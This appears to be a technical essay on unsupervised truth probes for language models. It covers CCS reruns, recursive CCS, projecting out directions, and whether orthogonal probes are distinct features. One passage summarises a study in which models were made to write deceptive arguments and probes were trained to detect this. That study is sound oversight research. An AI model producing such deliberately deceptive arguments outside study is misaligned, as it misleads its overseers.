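Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features their own directions and placed the other 20 in one plane. The 80 recurred in nearly every run, while the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time.

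The evidence is weaker in GPT-2 because the unstable features spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, and two subspaces that large would overlap a good deal by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues also say they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises in this way.

If something similar happens with CCS, 30 runs might return 30 different mixtures of the same two or three features. Counting directions would then give 30, even though they span only two or three dimensions. A researcher could check this by collecting the directions from 30 runs, finding how many dimensions account for most of their length, and testing whether the directions from another 30 runs lie in the same dimensions. Neither Roger nor Schouten and Bloem report such a test. A small number of dimensions would suggest that the model has few features in the stricter sense, but a researcher would still have to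 choose among the mixtures, since they can sort questions differently.

An autoencoder has to reconstruct the whole activation, so every run needs to cover all the directions that matter much. But a CCS run returns only one direction, so even many runs may miss a dimension completely.

### Why reruns give only a lower bound

If a fraction s of runs reaches a particular solution, n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. If 5% of runs reach it, 10 runs all miss it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and 30 runs all miss it about 21% of the time.

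| Share of runs that reach the solution | Missed by 10 runs | Missed by 30 runs | Missed by 50 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 11% | 0.1% | under 0.01% | 14 |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 8% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 61% | 299 |

If all 30 runs find the same solution, as they seem to have done on cities, we can be 95% confident that a new run has at most a 9.5% chance of finding a different one. With ten runs, the limit is 26%. These limits don't show how many other solutions there are. The 9.5% could come from one other solution, or from 95 others, each with a 0.1% chance.

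Reruns are much better at ruling out the possibility that there are many equally likely solutions. If there were 20, each reached by 5% of runs, ten runs would reach about eight different ones on average. The runs on cities and amazon reached far fewer.

Running more seeds takes little compute, since a linear probe trains quickly, but it helps only with solutions that CCS has a reasonable chance of reaching. That chance depends on how strongly a feature shows up in the activations, and the model's own belief may show up weakly. The solution that matters for Burns's plan could be one that only one run in a thousand reaches.

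*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes a deliberately extreme example of a rule that a search doesn't find. The researchers made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and counted that poem as better. The rule is simple and perfectly consistent, but the labels from internal coherence maximization matched it no better than chance. The model had no reason to connect the sun with the quality of a poem.

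Fry and colleagues report two less artificial cases in which the CCS runs largely agreed with one another, but a much more accurate direction lay almost at right angles to theirs. On BoolQ, with UnifiedQA's encoder, 20 CCS runs had an average cosine of 0.81 with one another and were right on only 52% of the questions. The top principal component method, using the same contrast pairs and no labels, found a direction that was right on 78%. Its average cosine with the CCS directions was 0.02, about what a random direction would have. With DeBERTa on AG News, CCS scored 50% and the top principal component method 82.5%, again with a cosine close to zero.

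## Searches that exclude every direction already found

When CCS keeps returning the same direction, as it did on BoolQ, a researcher can make it look elsewhere by forbidding it to reuse any direction it has already returned. Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher, suggested running CCS under this rule. Fabien Roger tried it in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* and named it recursive CCS. It works like this:

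1. Train a CCS probe as usual and store its direction, w₁.
2. Train a second probe, allowing only directions orthogonal to w₁. Store the result as w₂.
3. Train a third probe, allowing only directions orthogonal to both w₁ and w₂.
4. Carry on like this, keeping each new direction orthogonal to all the stored ones.

A simple way to enforce the rule is to project out the stored directions before each round. For w₁, this means replacing every activation x with x − (x·w₁)w₁. This doesn't change the scores from a probe orthogonal to w₁, but it reduces every score from a probe along w₁ to zero. Each round removes one dimension, so the search has to end after 1,024 rounds for UnifiedQA and 4,096 for GPT-J.

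Burns's plan was to find further features by requiring each new probe's answers to be uncorrelated with those of earlier probes. Recursive CCS only requires the probes' weights to be orthogonal, and two probes with orthogonal weights can give identical answers. Jiang (2026) gives a minimal example in *Refit the Probe*, where a model stores the same yes/no value y in two coordinates, making the activation (y, y). If the first probe reads the first coordinate, projecting it out leaves (0, y), and the next probe can read y from the second.

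### The same search with labels

A supervised version of this search is older than CCS. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection to remove an unwanted property, such as gender, from a set of vectors. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, projected out its direction, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated until no classifier did better than guessing. They also proved that the directions found this way are all orthogonal to one another.

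They first tried it on word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for single words. They took the 7,500 most male-associated and the 7,500 most female-associated words, as measured along the direction from "she" to "he", plus 7,500 neutral words. At first a linear classifier could tell the two genders apart perfectly. Its accuracy was down to 54.4% after ten rounds and 49.3% after 35. (A small nonlinear network still managed 85%.)

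The labels in this experiment came from one direction, "he" minus "she". Removing ten orthogonal directions didn't quite stop linear classifiers from recovering the labels, because other parts of the vectors are correlated with that direction. A search with labels can therefore be expected to find many orthogonal directions, and their number is weak evidence of how many different properties the vectors contain.

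CCS uses no labels, so its second round could return any consistent feature, such as whether the question mentions an animal, instead of finding truth again. Accurate later probes would be more interesting for this reason.

### Twenty accurate probes

Roger ran the search for 20 rounds on an 11-billion-parameter version of UnifiedQA and on GPT-J, normally using the last layer of UnifiedQA's encoder and the last layer of GPT-J. As in the comparison of seeds, Roger used ten seeds and only datasets on which a labelled probe was at least 90% accurate.

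When the probes were trained on all the datasets together, their average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds. The drop was especially small on UnifiedQA, where the first exclusion lowered the average from 92% to 91%. Roger concluded that at least 20 orthogonal directions are good candidates for the model's beliefs. The search stopped at 20, so there may be more.

Quirks of individual datasets probably don't explain this. Roger also found that a single CCS probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as a probe trained on that dataset alone. So the first direction, at least, tracks something the tasks have in common.

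The choice of datasets probably helped. A labelled probe reaches 90% accuracy only on datasets where a direction separates true from false texts well, and further good directions are easiest to find on those datasets. The result doesn't show whether 20 orthogonal probes would also work on a harder dataset such as RTE, where even a labelled probe on UnifiedQA reached only 71%.

The 20 probes also may not all be truth-like as measured by the CCS loss. Roger describes them as having low loss and high accuracy, but reports accuracy rather than loss for each round. Some of the study's ordinary CCS probes had a worse held-out loss than a constant guess would.

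Burns replied in a comment on Roger's post that the held-out loss isn't essential for an unsupervised method, because a researcher can add the questions of interest to the training set without knowing the answers. But with a few hundred pairs, even a random labelling can have a training loss near zero, so accuracy is better evidence than training loss that these 20 directions are related to truth.

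### How well untrained probes do

Random probes averaged 75% on some easy datasets, partly because each was scored with the better of its two signs. Without that choice the average would be 50%, because a random direction is as likely to come up as its reverse. But if a probe answered 400 questions by tossing a coin, choosing the better sign would raise its expected accuracy only to about 52%, so most of the gap must come from the activations.

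A rough calculation shows how strong the effect in the activations must be. CCS answers "Yes" when p₊ is larger than p₋, so only the difference between the two activations of a pair matters. Suppose this difference is a fixed vector m when the correct answer is "Yes" and −m when it is "No", plus random noise spread over many dimensions. Let s² be the squared length of m divided by the total variance of the noise. The average accuracy of random probes, with the better sign chosen, is then

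½ + arctan(s)/π

which is 75% when s = 1. In that case the correct answer would account for half of all the variation in the differences.

Real noise is less tidy than this, but the conclusion fits Burns's interpretation of the result, that accurate directions can be quite salient. Burns wasn't very surprised to see this on the easiest datasets and on UnifiedQA, which was trained to answer questions, but doubted it would hold for most models and datasets. Burns remembered checking one narrow setting, where random probes did little better than chance.

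Roger wrote that CCS beats this baseline of random probes, but "not by a huge margin". Burns disagreed, pointing out that going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts errors to a fifth. In recursive CCS, a later probe with 75% accuracy on an easy dataset would be no evidence of another candidate, since a random direction does equally well. The UnifiedQA probes stayed well above 75%.

### One projection that removes the linear signal

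Roger also tried projecting out the mean-difference direction, which runs from the average activation of false statements to that of true ones. The accuracy of both CCS and probes trained with labels then fell to about 50%. Projecting out the first CCS direction had lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's probes by only one percentage point.

For the labelled probes, this is more or less what theory predicts for any data. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from activations, proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when all the classes have the same average. The usual losses for training linear probes are convex. The main step of the proof is short:

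- After the projection, true and false statements have the same average activation, so any linear score has the same average on both.
- With a convex loss, the average loss over a group is at least as large as the loss at the group's average score.
- Giving every statement that average score is therefore at least as good as using the probe.

One commenter got the same collapse with made-up data in which two separate dimensions predicted the label, and Roger agreed that it isn't specific to neural networks.

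The theorem is about loss, but accuracy can behave differently. Suppose nine out of ten true statements score +1 and the tenth scores −9, while nine out of ten false statements score −1 and the tenth scores +9. Both averages are zero, but a threshold at zero classifies 90% of the statements correctly. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) discusses this sensitivity to outliers, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still rank one class above the other when their averages are equal. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that CCS will fail, because the CCS loss isn't convex, and this makes CCS's failure the more informative half of Roger's result.

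CCS doesn't find the mean-difference direction by itself because a probe can classify perfectly without it. In the example of the activation (y, y), a probe that reads only the first coordinate gets every answer right, so training does not push it to use the second. Projecting out that probe's direction leaves (0, y), which still contains the answer, whereas projecting out the mean-difference direction, (1, 1), leaves (0, 0).

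Haghighatkhah and colleagues found the same thing with gendered words. One projection along the mean difference did what took iterative nullspace projection 10 to 15 rounds. They attribute this to the longer procedure's use of a support vector machine, whose direction depends mostly on the points at the edges of the two groups, while the mean difference depends on every point. When they followed their single projection with random ones, they also reproduced the longer procedure's other effects on the embeddings. Some of that procedure's later rounds may therefore do little more than remove random directions.

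Roger concluded from the mean-difference result that "intrinsic redundancy" in the data isn't the reason recursive CCS finds many directions. But redundant data can give the same result. The activation (y, y), for example, contains two copies of the same value, and one projection removes both. When a commenter made a similar objection, Roger conceded that the answer depends on how you define redundancy.

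Removing the mean-difference direction gives a count of one, while removing CCS directions from the same activations gives a count of at least 20. An unsupervised search can't use the first method as it stands, because computing the mean difference requires labels. Burns suggested using CCS to sort the examples into two groups, then taking the difference between the groups' averages.

### Why Roger counted 20 bits

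Choosing one of 20 directions takes about 4.3 bits (log₂ 20). Roger argued that identifying the model's beliefs would take at least 20 bits, because combinations of the directions are often good candidates too. If each direction can be included or left out, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, and picking one takes 20 bits. Allowing weights other than 0 and 1 would require more bits.

The consistency requirement doesn't rule out these combinations. If two probes each give the halves of a pair exactly opposite scores, so does their sum. If higher scores mean "true" for both probes, their sum is right wherever both are right, so adding a probe with 91% accuracy to one with 92% gives a probe with at least 83% accuracy.

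Roger said that combinations of two probes had low loss and high accuracy once their magnitude and constant were adjusted. The post doesn't include those experiments, because Roger had run them with an older version of the code. They combined only two probes at a time, so it is an extrapolation to say that all million combinations are good candidates. The 83% guarantee doesn't extend to sums of many probes.

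If Roger's figure is right, choosing among the directions gets much harder. Five tests are enough to choose among 20 directions. If each test is independently right 95% of the time, all five would be right 77% of the time, but 20 tests would all be right only 36% of the time. These odds matter only if the directions give different answers, and Burns replied that the experiment doesn't show that they do.

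### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have published a run of recursive CCS on a model from 2025 or 2026. Researchers have applied ordinary CCS to newer models, but to answer other questions. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* reports 100 runs at the middle layer of Gemma 3, a Google model from 2025. Seventy reached at least 90% on held-out factual questions, but nothing prevented separate runs from finding the same direction. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) trained CCS probes at every layer of 16 models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, to see whether the probes separate harmful statements from safe ones.

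The figure of 20 therefore rests on one study of two models from 2020 and 2021. The evidence is strongest for UnifiedQA, whose training on question answering may make truth unusually easy to find. GPT-J, which was trained only to predict text, is more like the base models that developers build today, but CCS was less reliable on it. Adding "That's right!" after the answer greatly reduced CCS's accuracy at the last layer. Probes eight layers earlier were less affected by such additions. The number of good orthogonal probes could well also depend on the layer and the token.

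*Truth Forest* (2023) ran a similar search with labels, training several truth probes while penalising any overlap between their directions. It reports that a stronger penalty left fewer probes that worked, although those performed about equally well. This gives some reason to doubt that accurate orthogonal directions are always plentiful.

In the closest work on newer models, *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) used iterative nullspace projection on six models based on Qwen 2.5. They had each model write arguments for right and wrong answers to exam questions, then trained probes to tell the deceptive arguments from the honest ones. They report about 20 deception-related directions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and nearly 100 each in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

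These numbers aren't comparable with Roger's 20. Boxo and colleagues continued until accuracy reached chance, so their count includes probes that were barely better than guessing. They also trained their probes with labels, so every round targeted the same distinction. If recursive CCS behaves similarly, larger models might give longer lists, but this experiment can't show whether those lists would contain more distinct features.

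A search that excludes every direction already found can evidently return dozens of orthogonal directions for one bit of information, so the directions are not necessarily separate features. Jiang trained small four-layer networks to read a string of 0s and 1s and track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even, which is one bit. Jiang then removed probe directions one at a time, up to a limit of 100, from activations with 128 numbers. Depending on the architecture, it took an average of 66 to 100 removals before a new probe did no better than chance or the search reached its limit.

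A different test on a recent model found far fewer truth-like directions. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, took pairs of true and false sentences and found the directions along which their activations differed most. On facts that Qwen2.5-1.5B knew, the first direction ranked a random true sentence above a random false one 93.8% of the time. Adding the second direction gave 93.1%, which was no improvement. A probe that could use every dimension reached 98.9%, so the first direction lacked some information that helps separate true sentences from false ones.

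Vicidomini's test checks whether a second direction improves on the first, while recursive CCS checks whether it works without the first. If the activation is (y, y), the second coordinate passes only the recursive CCS test, because it works without the first but doesn't improve on it.

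## When two probes count as different features

In the comments on *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Burns suggested that the 20 orthogonal probes might all be one feature. Burns asked how many of their directions are functionally equivalent, meaning that they sort statements into the same two groups. Burns would count the whole 20-dimensional space as one candidate if everything in it gives roughly the same split into true and false, and Burns's best guess was that it does. This can happen because many different flat boundaries fit between two clusters of points that lie far apart in a high-dimensional space, and each boundary belongs to a probe with its own direction.

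For Burns's plan, it is natural to count two probes as the same feature if they always give the same answer, because it then makes no difference which one a researcher picks. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, make a similar distinction for whole language models. Representational similarity compares weights and activations, while functional similarity compares what the models do with the same inputs. Recursive CCS counts directions, so its count is representational.

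### Orthogonal weights and uncorrelated outputs

Burns proposed looking for a second feature whose output is uncorrelated with the first's. Recursive CCS instead requires the probes' weights to be orthogonal, and the two conditions can produce very different lists of features.

The cosine between two probes with weights w and v depends only on the weights. The correlation between their scores also depends on the data:

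correlation = wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw · vᵀΣv)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, whose entry in row i and column j is the covariance between the i-th and j-th numbers of an activation. The numerator is the covariance between the two scores, and the denominator scales it by how much each score varies. If every number varied equally and no two were correlated, Σ would be a multiple of the identity matrix and the formula would reduce to the cosine. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so the formula's value can differ a lot from the cosine.

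Suppose an activation has only 20 numbers. Each equals +1 for a true statement or −1 for a false one, plus its own normally distributed noise with variance 0.1. True and false statements are equally common. Twenty probes each read one number and answer "true" if it is positive.

- Each probe has a weight on a different number, so any two have a cosine of 0.
- Σ has 1.1 on the diagonal (1 from the truth value and 0.1 from the noise) and 1 everywhere else. The scores of any two probes therefore have a correlation of 1/1.1, or 0.91.
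- A probe is wrong only if its noise exceeds 1 in the wrong direction. That is 3.16 standard deviations, which happens for about 0.08% of statements. Two probes disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so they agree on about 99.8% of statements.

A recursive search could return all 20 of these probes, each about 99.9% accurate. All 20 read the same bit, although Roger described orthogonal probes as using "completely different information".

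The example also reproduces the other half of Roger's findings. The average direction weights all 20 numbers equally, so projecting it out subtracts their average from each one. This cancels the truth value exactly and leaves only noise. A single projection therefore removes a signal that a recursive search could find 20 times. If the search found the average direction first, it would find nothing more and return a count of one.

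Burns's version of the search behaves differently. After the first probe, which reads the first number, the next set of weights v must satisfy

1.1v₁ + v₂ + … + v₂₀ = 0

so that the two scores are uncorrelated. This makes v orthogonal to Σw₁, which is (1.1, 1, …, 1), instead of to w₁. That vector has a cosine of 0.9998 with the average direction, so the condition removes nearly all of the signal. The best probe that satisfies it puts −1 on the first number and 1.1/19 on each of the others. The truth value then contributes only 0.1 to the score, against noise with a standard deviation of 0.33, and the probe is right on just 62% of statements. The search with orthogonal weights finds 20 accurate probes in this data, and the search with uncorrelated scores finds one.

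Recursive CCS could easily be made to find probes with uncorrelated scores by projecting out Σw instead of w after each round, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Whitening the activations first has the same effect. It rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction and no two coordinates are correlated. Probes with orthogonal weights then have uncorrelated scores.

Two features that are both usually right must usually agree, but their scores can still be uncorrelated. Suppose a model stores the truth t and human opinion h as two separate numbers, each +1 or −1, and people are right on 90% of questions. The two answers then have a correlation of 0.8. The search has to decorrelate only the scores, and the weights (−0.8, 1) give the score h − 0.8t, which has no correlation with t. This score is 0.2h where people are right and 1.8h where they are wrong, so its sign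 always matches the human answer.

Noise makes this less perfect. If each number has noise of variance 0.1, as before, the uncorrelated probe gives the human answer on about 76% of the questions people get right and nearly all of those they get wrong. It would be a useful second candidate, since it is reliable on the questions where the two features disagree. The condition can therefore discard noisy copies and keep a real second feature, but only if the dataset includes such questions.

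### The argument over redundancy

The commenter Alex Mennen used a general form of the 20-number example to dispute Roger's claim that the data had no "intrinsic redundancy". If n numbers each equal some quantity X plus a tiny amount of noise, they are plainly redundant, yet subtracting their average from each one removes all information about X.

Roger then distinguished two kinds of redundancy. Data has "high correlation redundancy" if many orthogonal directions each predict the label, and Roger agreed that both the toy examples and real datasets have it. Data has "high ablation redundancy" if no single projection can remove the information, and Roger had meant to rule out only this kind.

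Mennen's reply was that the second property measures nonlinearity and has nothing to do with redundancy. The argument is short:

1. Suppose a feature is a linear function of the activation, f(x) = v·x + c.
2. Project out the direction Σv. A linear probe on what remains can use only weights w that are orthogonal to Σv.
3. The covariance between that probe's score and the feature is wᵀΣv, which is zero.

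A single projection leaves no linear score correlated with the feature, however many copies of it the activation contains. If the activations are also normally distributed, uncorrelated scores are independent, so the projected activations carry no information even about a yes/no feature that depends on whether v·x exceeds a threshold.

Σv is the direction that Burns's version of the search would project out after finding a probe v. It's also closely related to the mean difference. Truth is a yes/no label rather than a linear score, but *LEACE* shows that true and false statements have the same average activation exactly when the label has zero covariance with every number in the activation. The vector of those covariances points along the mean difference, so Roger's single projection works whether or not the data is redundant.

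Mennen also gave an example with a nonlinear feature. Let x and y be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the feature be x² + y². Someone who sees neither number should expect the feature to be 2, while someone who sees x can make a better estimate, x² + 1. If x is then removed, y gives an equally good estimate, y² + 1, even though the two numbers share no information and what x added is permanently lost. Equal accuracy after a removal therefore doesn't prove redundancy either.

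Roger eventually agreed that only nonlinear features can survive a single projection, but kept the definition of redundancy. In ordinary usage, something is redundant if it can be left out without losing meaning, but here removing one direction loses all the linear information. Roger and Mennen still disagreed about why CCS misses that direction. Roger thought the truth feature was nonlinear in some regular way, while Mennen pointed out that CCS isn't trained to find the direction. Neither position implies that the 20 probes are 20 different features.

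Schouten and Bloem distinguish two kinds of direction, which makes it clearer what the two searches find. The first is perpendicular to a boundary that separates true from false activations. The second is the direction in which an activation has to move to get from the false version of a statement to the true one. The two are the same if every other feature is orthogonal to the one of interest, and can differ otherwise. In the 20-number example, (1, 1, …, 1) is the only direction of the second kind, but there are many good directions of the first kind. A probe's accuracy tests whether its direction is of the first kind, and adding the direction to a running model's activations tests whether it is of the second.

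Burns took the mean-difference result as a sign that there is functionally just one truth-like feature. The result is some evidence for that, but two kinds of feature could remain after the projection without being detected.

The first is nonlinear. After *LEACE* has matched the averages of two classes, a nonlinear probe can still tell them apart along directions where one class varies more than the other. *MANCE* (2026), a method for removing concepts from activations, therefore also projects out the two directions with the largest difference in variance.

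The second is a feature that tracks truth on some topics and reverses it on others. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, y and g·y, where y is the truth value and g is +1 for geography and −1 for climate. With equally many questions on each topic, g·y averages zero for both true and false statements, so the mean difference between them lies entirely along y. Projecting out that direction leaves g·y. A probe that reads g·y has a low CCS loss, but it is 50% accurate overall and functionally quite different from truth. Roger reported that accuracy fell to about 50% after the projection, which this feature would also produce. The CCS loss after the projection would show whether such a feature was left.

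Information also survives this way in real image models. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* applied *LEACE* to the activations of four vision models for 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs. In all four models, the erased attribute could still be detected among photographs that shared the other attribute in the pair.

### How many orthogonal directions one feature can supply

Cosine similarity doesn't settle whether 20 orthogonal probes all reflect one underlying direction. The probes can't all be very close to that direction, but they don't need to be very close to reflect it.

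Suppose m orthogonal directions each have a cosine of at least δ with a direction d of length one. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of those cosines add up to at most the squared length of d, which is 1. So mδ² is at most 1, and m is at most 1/δ².

| Cosine with the shared direction | Angle | Most orthogonal directions possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 60° | 4 |
| 0.3 | 73° | 11 |
| 0.22 | 77° | 20 |
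| 0.1 | 84° | 100 |

Twenty orthogonal probes can thus each have a cosine of 1/√20, or about 0.22, with the same direction. In UnifiedQA's 1,024 dimensions, that is about seven times the standard deviation of the cosine between random directions. The cosines can also be unequal. If the first probe has a cosine of 0.5, the other 19 can still have about 0.2 each.

A version of this bound from an online forum allows directions that are only nearly orthogonal, with cosines of up to ε between them. Its limit is about twice as high as it should be, because the derivation counts each pair of directions once instead of twice. The corrected limit is (1 − δ²)/(δ² − ε) + 1 when ε is smaller than δ². For δ = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, this gives 12 directions, compared with 23 in the forum version. If ε is larger than δ², the possible number of directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions,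 so a search that only discourages overlap could return a far longer list than one that forbids it.

A probe with a cosine of 0.22 to the average direction is accurate only if the clusters are far enough apart. In the 20-number example, the centre of each cluster is 14.1 noise standard deviations from the midpoint between them. Along a probe with cosine δ to the average direction, that distance is 14.1δ. An accuracy of 90% requires a distance of only 1.28, so a cosine of 0.09 (an angle of 85 degrees) is enough. If the same two clusters lay in a space with more dimensions and the same noise in each, up to 121 orthogonal probes could be 90% accurate while all reading the same bit. Moving the clusters twice as far apart would quadruple that number without adding a feature.

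Roger could have checked how much of this applies to UnifiedQA by measuring the cosine between each of the 20 probes and the mean-difference direction. The squared cosines add up to the share of the squared mean difference that the 20 rounds have removed. Once this share reaches 1, the remaining activations of true and false statements have the same average, and linear probes trained with labels can find no further difference between them.

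### What rates of agreement would show

Functional equivalence concerns whether two probes give the same answers, so the obvious measure is output agreement, the share of questions on which their answers match. Accuracy determines agreement only loosely. If two probes are each 90% accurate, they could be wrong on the same 10% of questions and always agree, or wrong on two separate sets of 10% and disagree on 20%, so their agreement can be anywhere from 80% to 100%.

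If the errors are independent, both probes are right 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both wrong 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). With only two possible answers, being wrong together also counts as agreement, so they agree on 82%. Goel and colleagues use this expected rate as the zero point of an existing measure called error consistency:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

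Two probes that are each 90% accurate score 0.89 if they agree on 98% of questions, but 0 if they agree on 82%, because they would agree that often if their errors were independent.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the overlap of errors in terms of the error rates p₁ and p₂ and the correlation ρ between the errors:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

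They apply it to false claims that two models both accept, but the formula holds for any two sets of errors. For two 90% probes it gives the following:

| Relation between the errors | Both wrong | Exactly one wrong | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never on the same question | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Independent | 1% | 18% | 82% |
| Correlation of 0.28 | 3.5% | 13% | 87% |
| Always on the same questions | 10% | 0% | 100% |

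The first two probes that Roger's search found on UnifiedQA had average accuracies of 92% and 91%, so they agree on between 83% and 99% of the questions. If the agreement is close to 99%, Burns's guess would be right and the second probe would add almost nothing, but at around 83% the probes would disagree on one question in six.

Nobody appears to have published agreement rates for probes found by recursive CCS. The nearest figures come from Gorbett and colleagues, who trained probes with labels on 15 open-weight models (1.7 to 405 billion parameters) and tested them on five datasets. On false claims, the errors of probes on two different models had an average correlation of 0.28, which is the basis for the third row of the table. For mean-difference probes, the correlation was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. Probes that read the same activations of the same model would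 presumably share more of their errors.

A discussion about combining the 20 probes offers some indirect evidence. One commenter told Roger they expected the combination to beat the best single probe, since orthogonal probes should use nearly uncorrelated information. Roger doubted it because a weighted sum of linear probes is itself a linear probe, so training with labels should already have found any combination that was much better. Another commenter replied that averaging often helps on new data anyway, by cancelling uncorrelated errors, but no one reported trying it with these probes.

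Roger's argument gives a rough test of whether the probes' errors are independent. If 20 probes were each 90% accurate with independent errors, a majority vote would fail on about seven questions in a million. Adding up their scores would do about as well, and the sum would be a linear probe, so a good labelled probe on the same activations should be almost perfect. But on UnifiedQA's encoder, Fry and colleagues' labelled probes reached only 93% on the IMDB film reviews and 95% on the Amazon product reviews. Those probes may have missed a better direction, because training on a few hundred examples is unreliable in 1,024 dimensions. Otherwise, the 20 probes must make many of the same mistakes, perhaps on reviews that are ambiguous or wrongly labelled. This favours Burns's interpretation, at least on these datasets, but is far from showing that the probes are equivalent.

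### Choosing a criterion

A researcher could use at least five criteria to decide whether a second probe has found a new feature. The table applies them to two cases. The first is a pair of probes from the 20-number example, which are noisy copies of one feature. The second is a probe for truth and a probe for human opinion, in a model that stores truth and opinion without noise in two separate numbers. For the first four criteria, the researcher has only questions that people answer correctly.

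| Criterion | Two noisy copies of truth | Truth and human opinion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine between the weights | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation between the scores | 0.91 | 1 |
| Agreement between the answers | 99.8% | 100% |
| Information about the label that the second adds to the first probe's answer | under 0.01 bits | 0 bits |
| Disagreement on questions that people get wrong | 0.2% | 100% |

Both pairs count as different features under cosine similarity and as the same feature under the next three criteria. If anything, truth and human opinion score as more alike than the two copies on those three. Only the last criterion classifies both pairs correctly.

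The fourth criterion is the idea behind *Conditional probing* (2021). To find what a representation adds to a baseline, the method trains one probe on the baseline alone, with zeros in place of the representation, and another on both together. The improvement in the loss measures the new information, because both probes have the baseline's information. This is better than subtracting the performance of separate probes. Two probes with 90% accuracy have a difference of zero whether they make the same mistakes or completely different ones, but using both helps only if the mistakes differ. Vicidomini's test follows the same logic, and found that a second truth direction didn't improve on the first.

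Counting candidates by added information requires labels, so it can't be used on the questions where an unsupervised probe would matter most. It can also count something that isn't truth-like. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a brain-imaging study, illustrates this second problem with two imaginary measurements. One equals the quantity of interest minus some noise, and the other is that same noise. Adding them with equal weights predicts the quantity perfectly, although the second measurement alone is unrelated to it. For a truth probe, the noise could be the effect of a prompt's wording. A direction that measures the wording would then add a lot of information without being a candidate for the model's beliefs.

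Output agreement needs no labels, and it directly measures whether choosing one probe over the other changes the answers. However, agreement on the questions tested doesn't show that the two probes would agree on others.

### Why easy questions are not enough

The difference between two probes' scores on an activation x is (w − v)·x, plus a constant. If the activations don't vary along w − v, the probes can give identical scores, as can happen with repeated CCS runs on a small dataset. In the example with truth and human opinion, w − v is (1, −1). Every question that people answer correctly produces either (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and both give a difference of zero. A question they answer incorrectly produces (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and the probes give opposite answers.

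On the easy questions, these activations look exactly like two copies of one feature, so any test that uses only those activations will give the same result as it would for a single feature. Projecting out the mean difference, (1, 1), leaves nothing behind on these questions, but it leaves both numbers unchanged on a question that people get wrong.

The correlation formula gives the same result because it contains Σ, which changes with the questions. If people are wrong on a fraction q of the questions, the scores for truth and human opinion have a correlation of 1 − 2q. This correlation is 1 when people are always right, 0.8 when they are wrong a tenth of the time, and 0 when they are wrong half the time. The number of functionally different features goes from one to two, even though the model and the probes stay the same.

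Testing two probes on more easy questions doesn't show whether they agree on the questions Burns's plan depends on, which no human can answer. If the probes agree on all of 1,000 easy questions, a researcher can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about 0.3% of questions of the same kind. Requiring high accuracy makes it even harder to tell probes apart, because accurate probes have to agree on most questions, whatever they represent. Roger kept only datasets on which a labelled probe reached 90% accuracy, so accurate probes could not differ much.

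A better experiment would run the 20 probes from recursive CCS on questions that people often get wrong or can't answer. This requires no labels and very little computing. The experiment should compare all 190 pairs of probes, because small disagreements can add up. If each probe agrees with the next on 99% of questions, the first and the twentieth might agree on only 81%. Researchers could then use the questions on which the probes differ to choose between them.

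If the probes agreed on these harder questions too, Burns could fairly count them as one candidate, though they could still all be wrong in the same way. Gorbett and colleagues found that probes trained on both a claim and its opposite often fail by accepting the false one and rejecting the true one. Checking for contradictions doesn't reveal this mistake, because the two answers are consistent. Gorbett and colleagues also used labels to train a detector that ranks the claims two models accept by how likely they are to be shared errors. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored up to 0.82 on the kinds of claims used in training, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets.

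## Principal components and eigenvalue spectra of contrast pairs

Recursive CCS searches for directions one at a time, and they can all carry the same information. Principal component analysis produces a ranked list of candidate directions in one calculation, and the scores along any two of them are uncorrelated.

The top principal component method uses only the first component, the direction along which contrast-pair differences vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variation orthogonal to all earlier ones. A researcher can treat the later ones as further candidates for truth-like features.

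Each component w satisfies

Σw = λw

where Σ is now the covariance matrix of the differences. In other words, w is an eigenvector of Σ, and its eigenvalue λ is the variance of the differences along w. The eigenvalues, listed from largest to smallest, are the spectrum. The covariance between the scores of two components w and v is wᵀΣv = λwᵀv, which is zero because w and v are orthogonal. So the components have orthogonal weights and uncorrelated scores. In recursive CCS it mattered a great deal whether the search projected out w or Σw. Here the two vectors point the same way, so it makes no difference.

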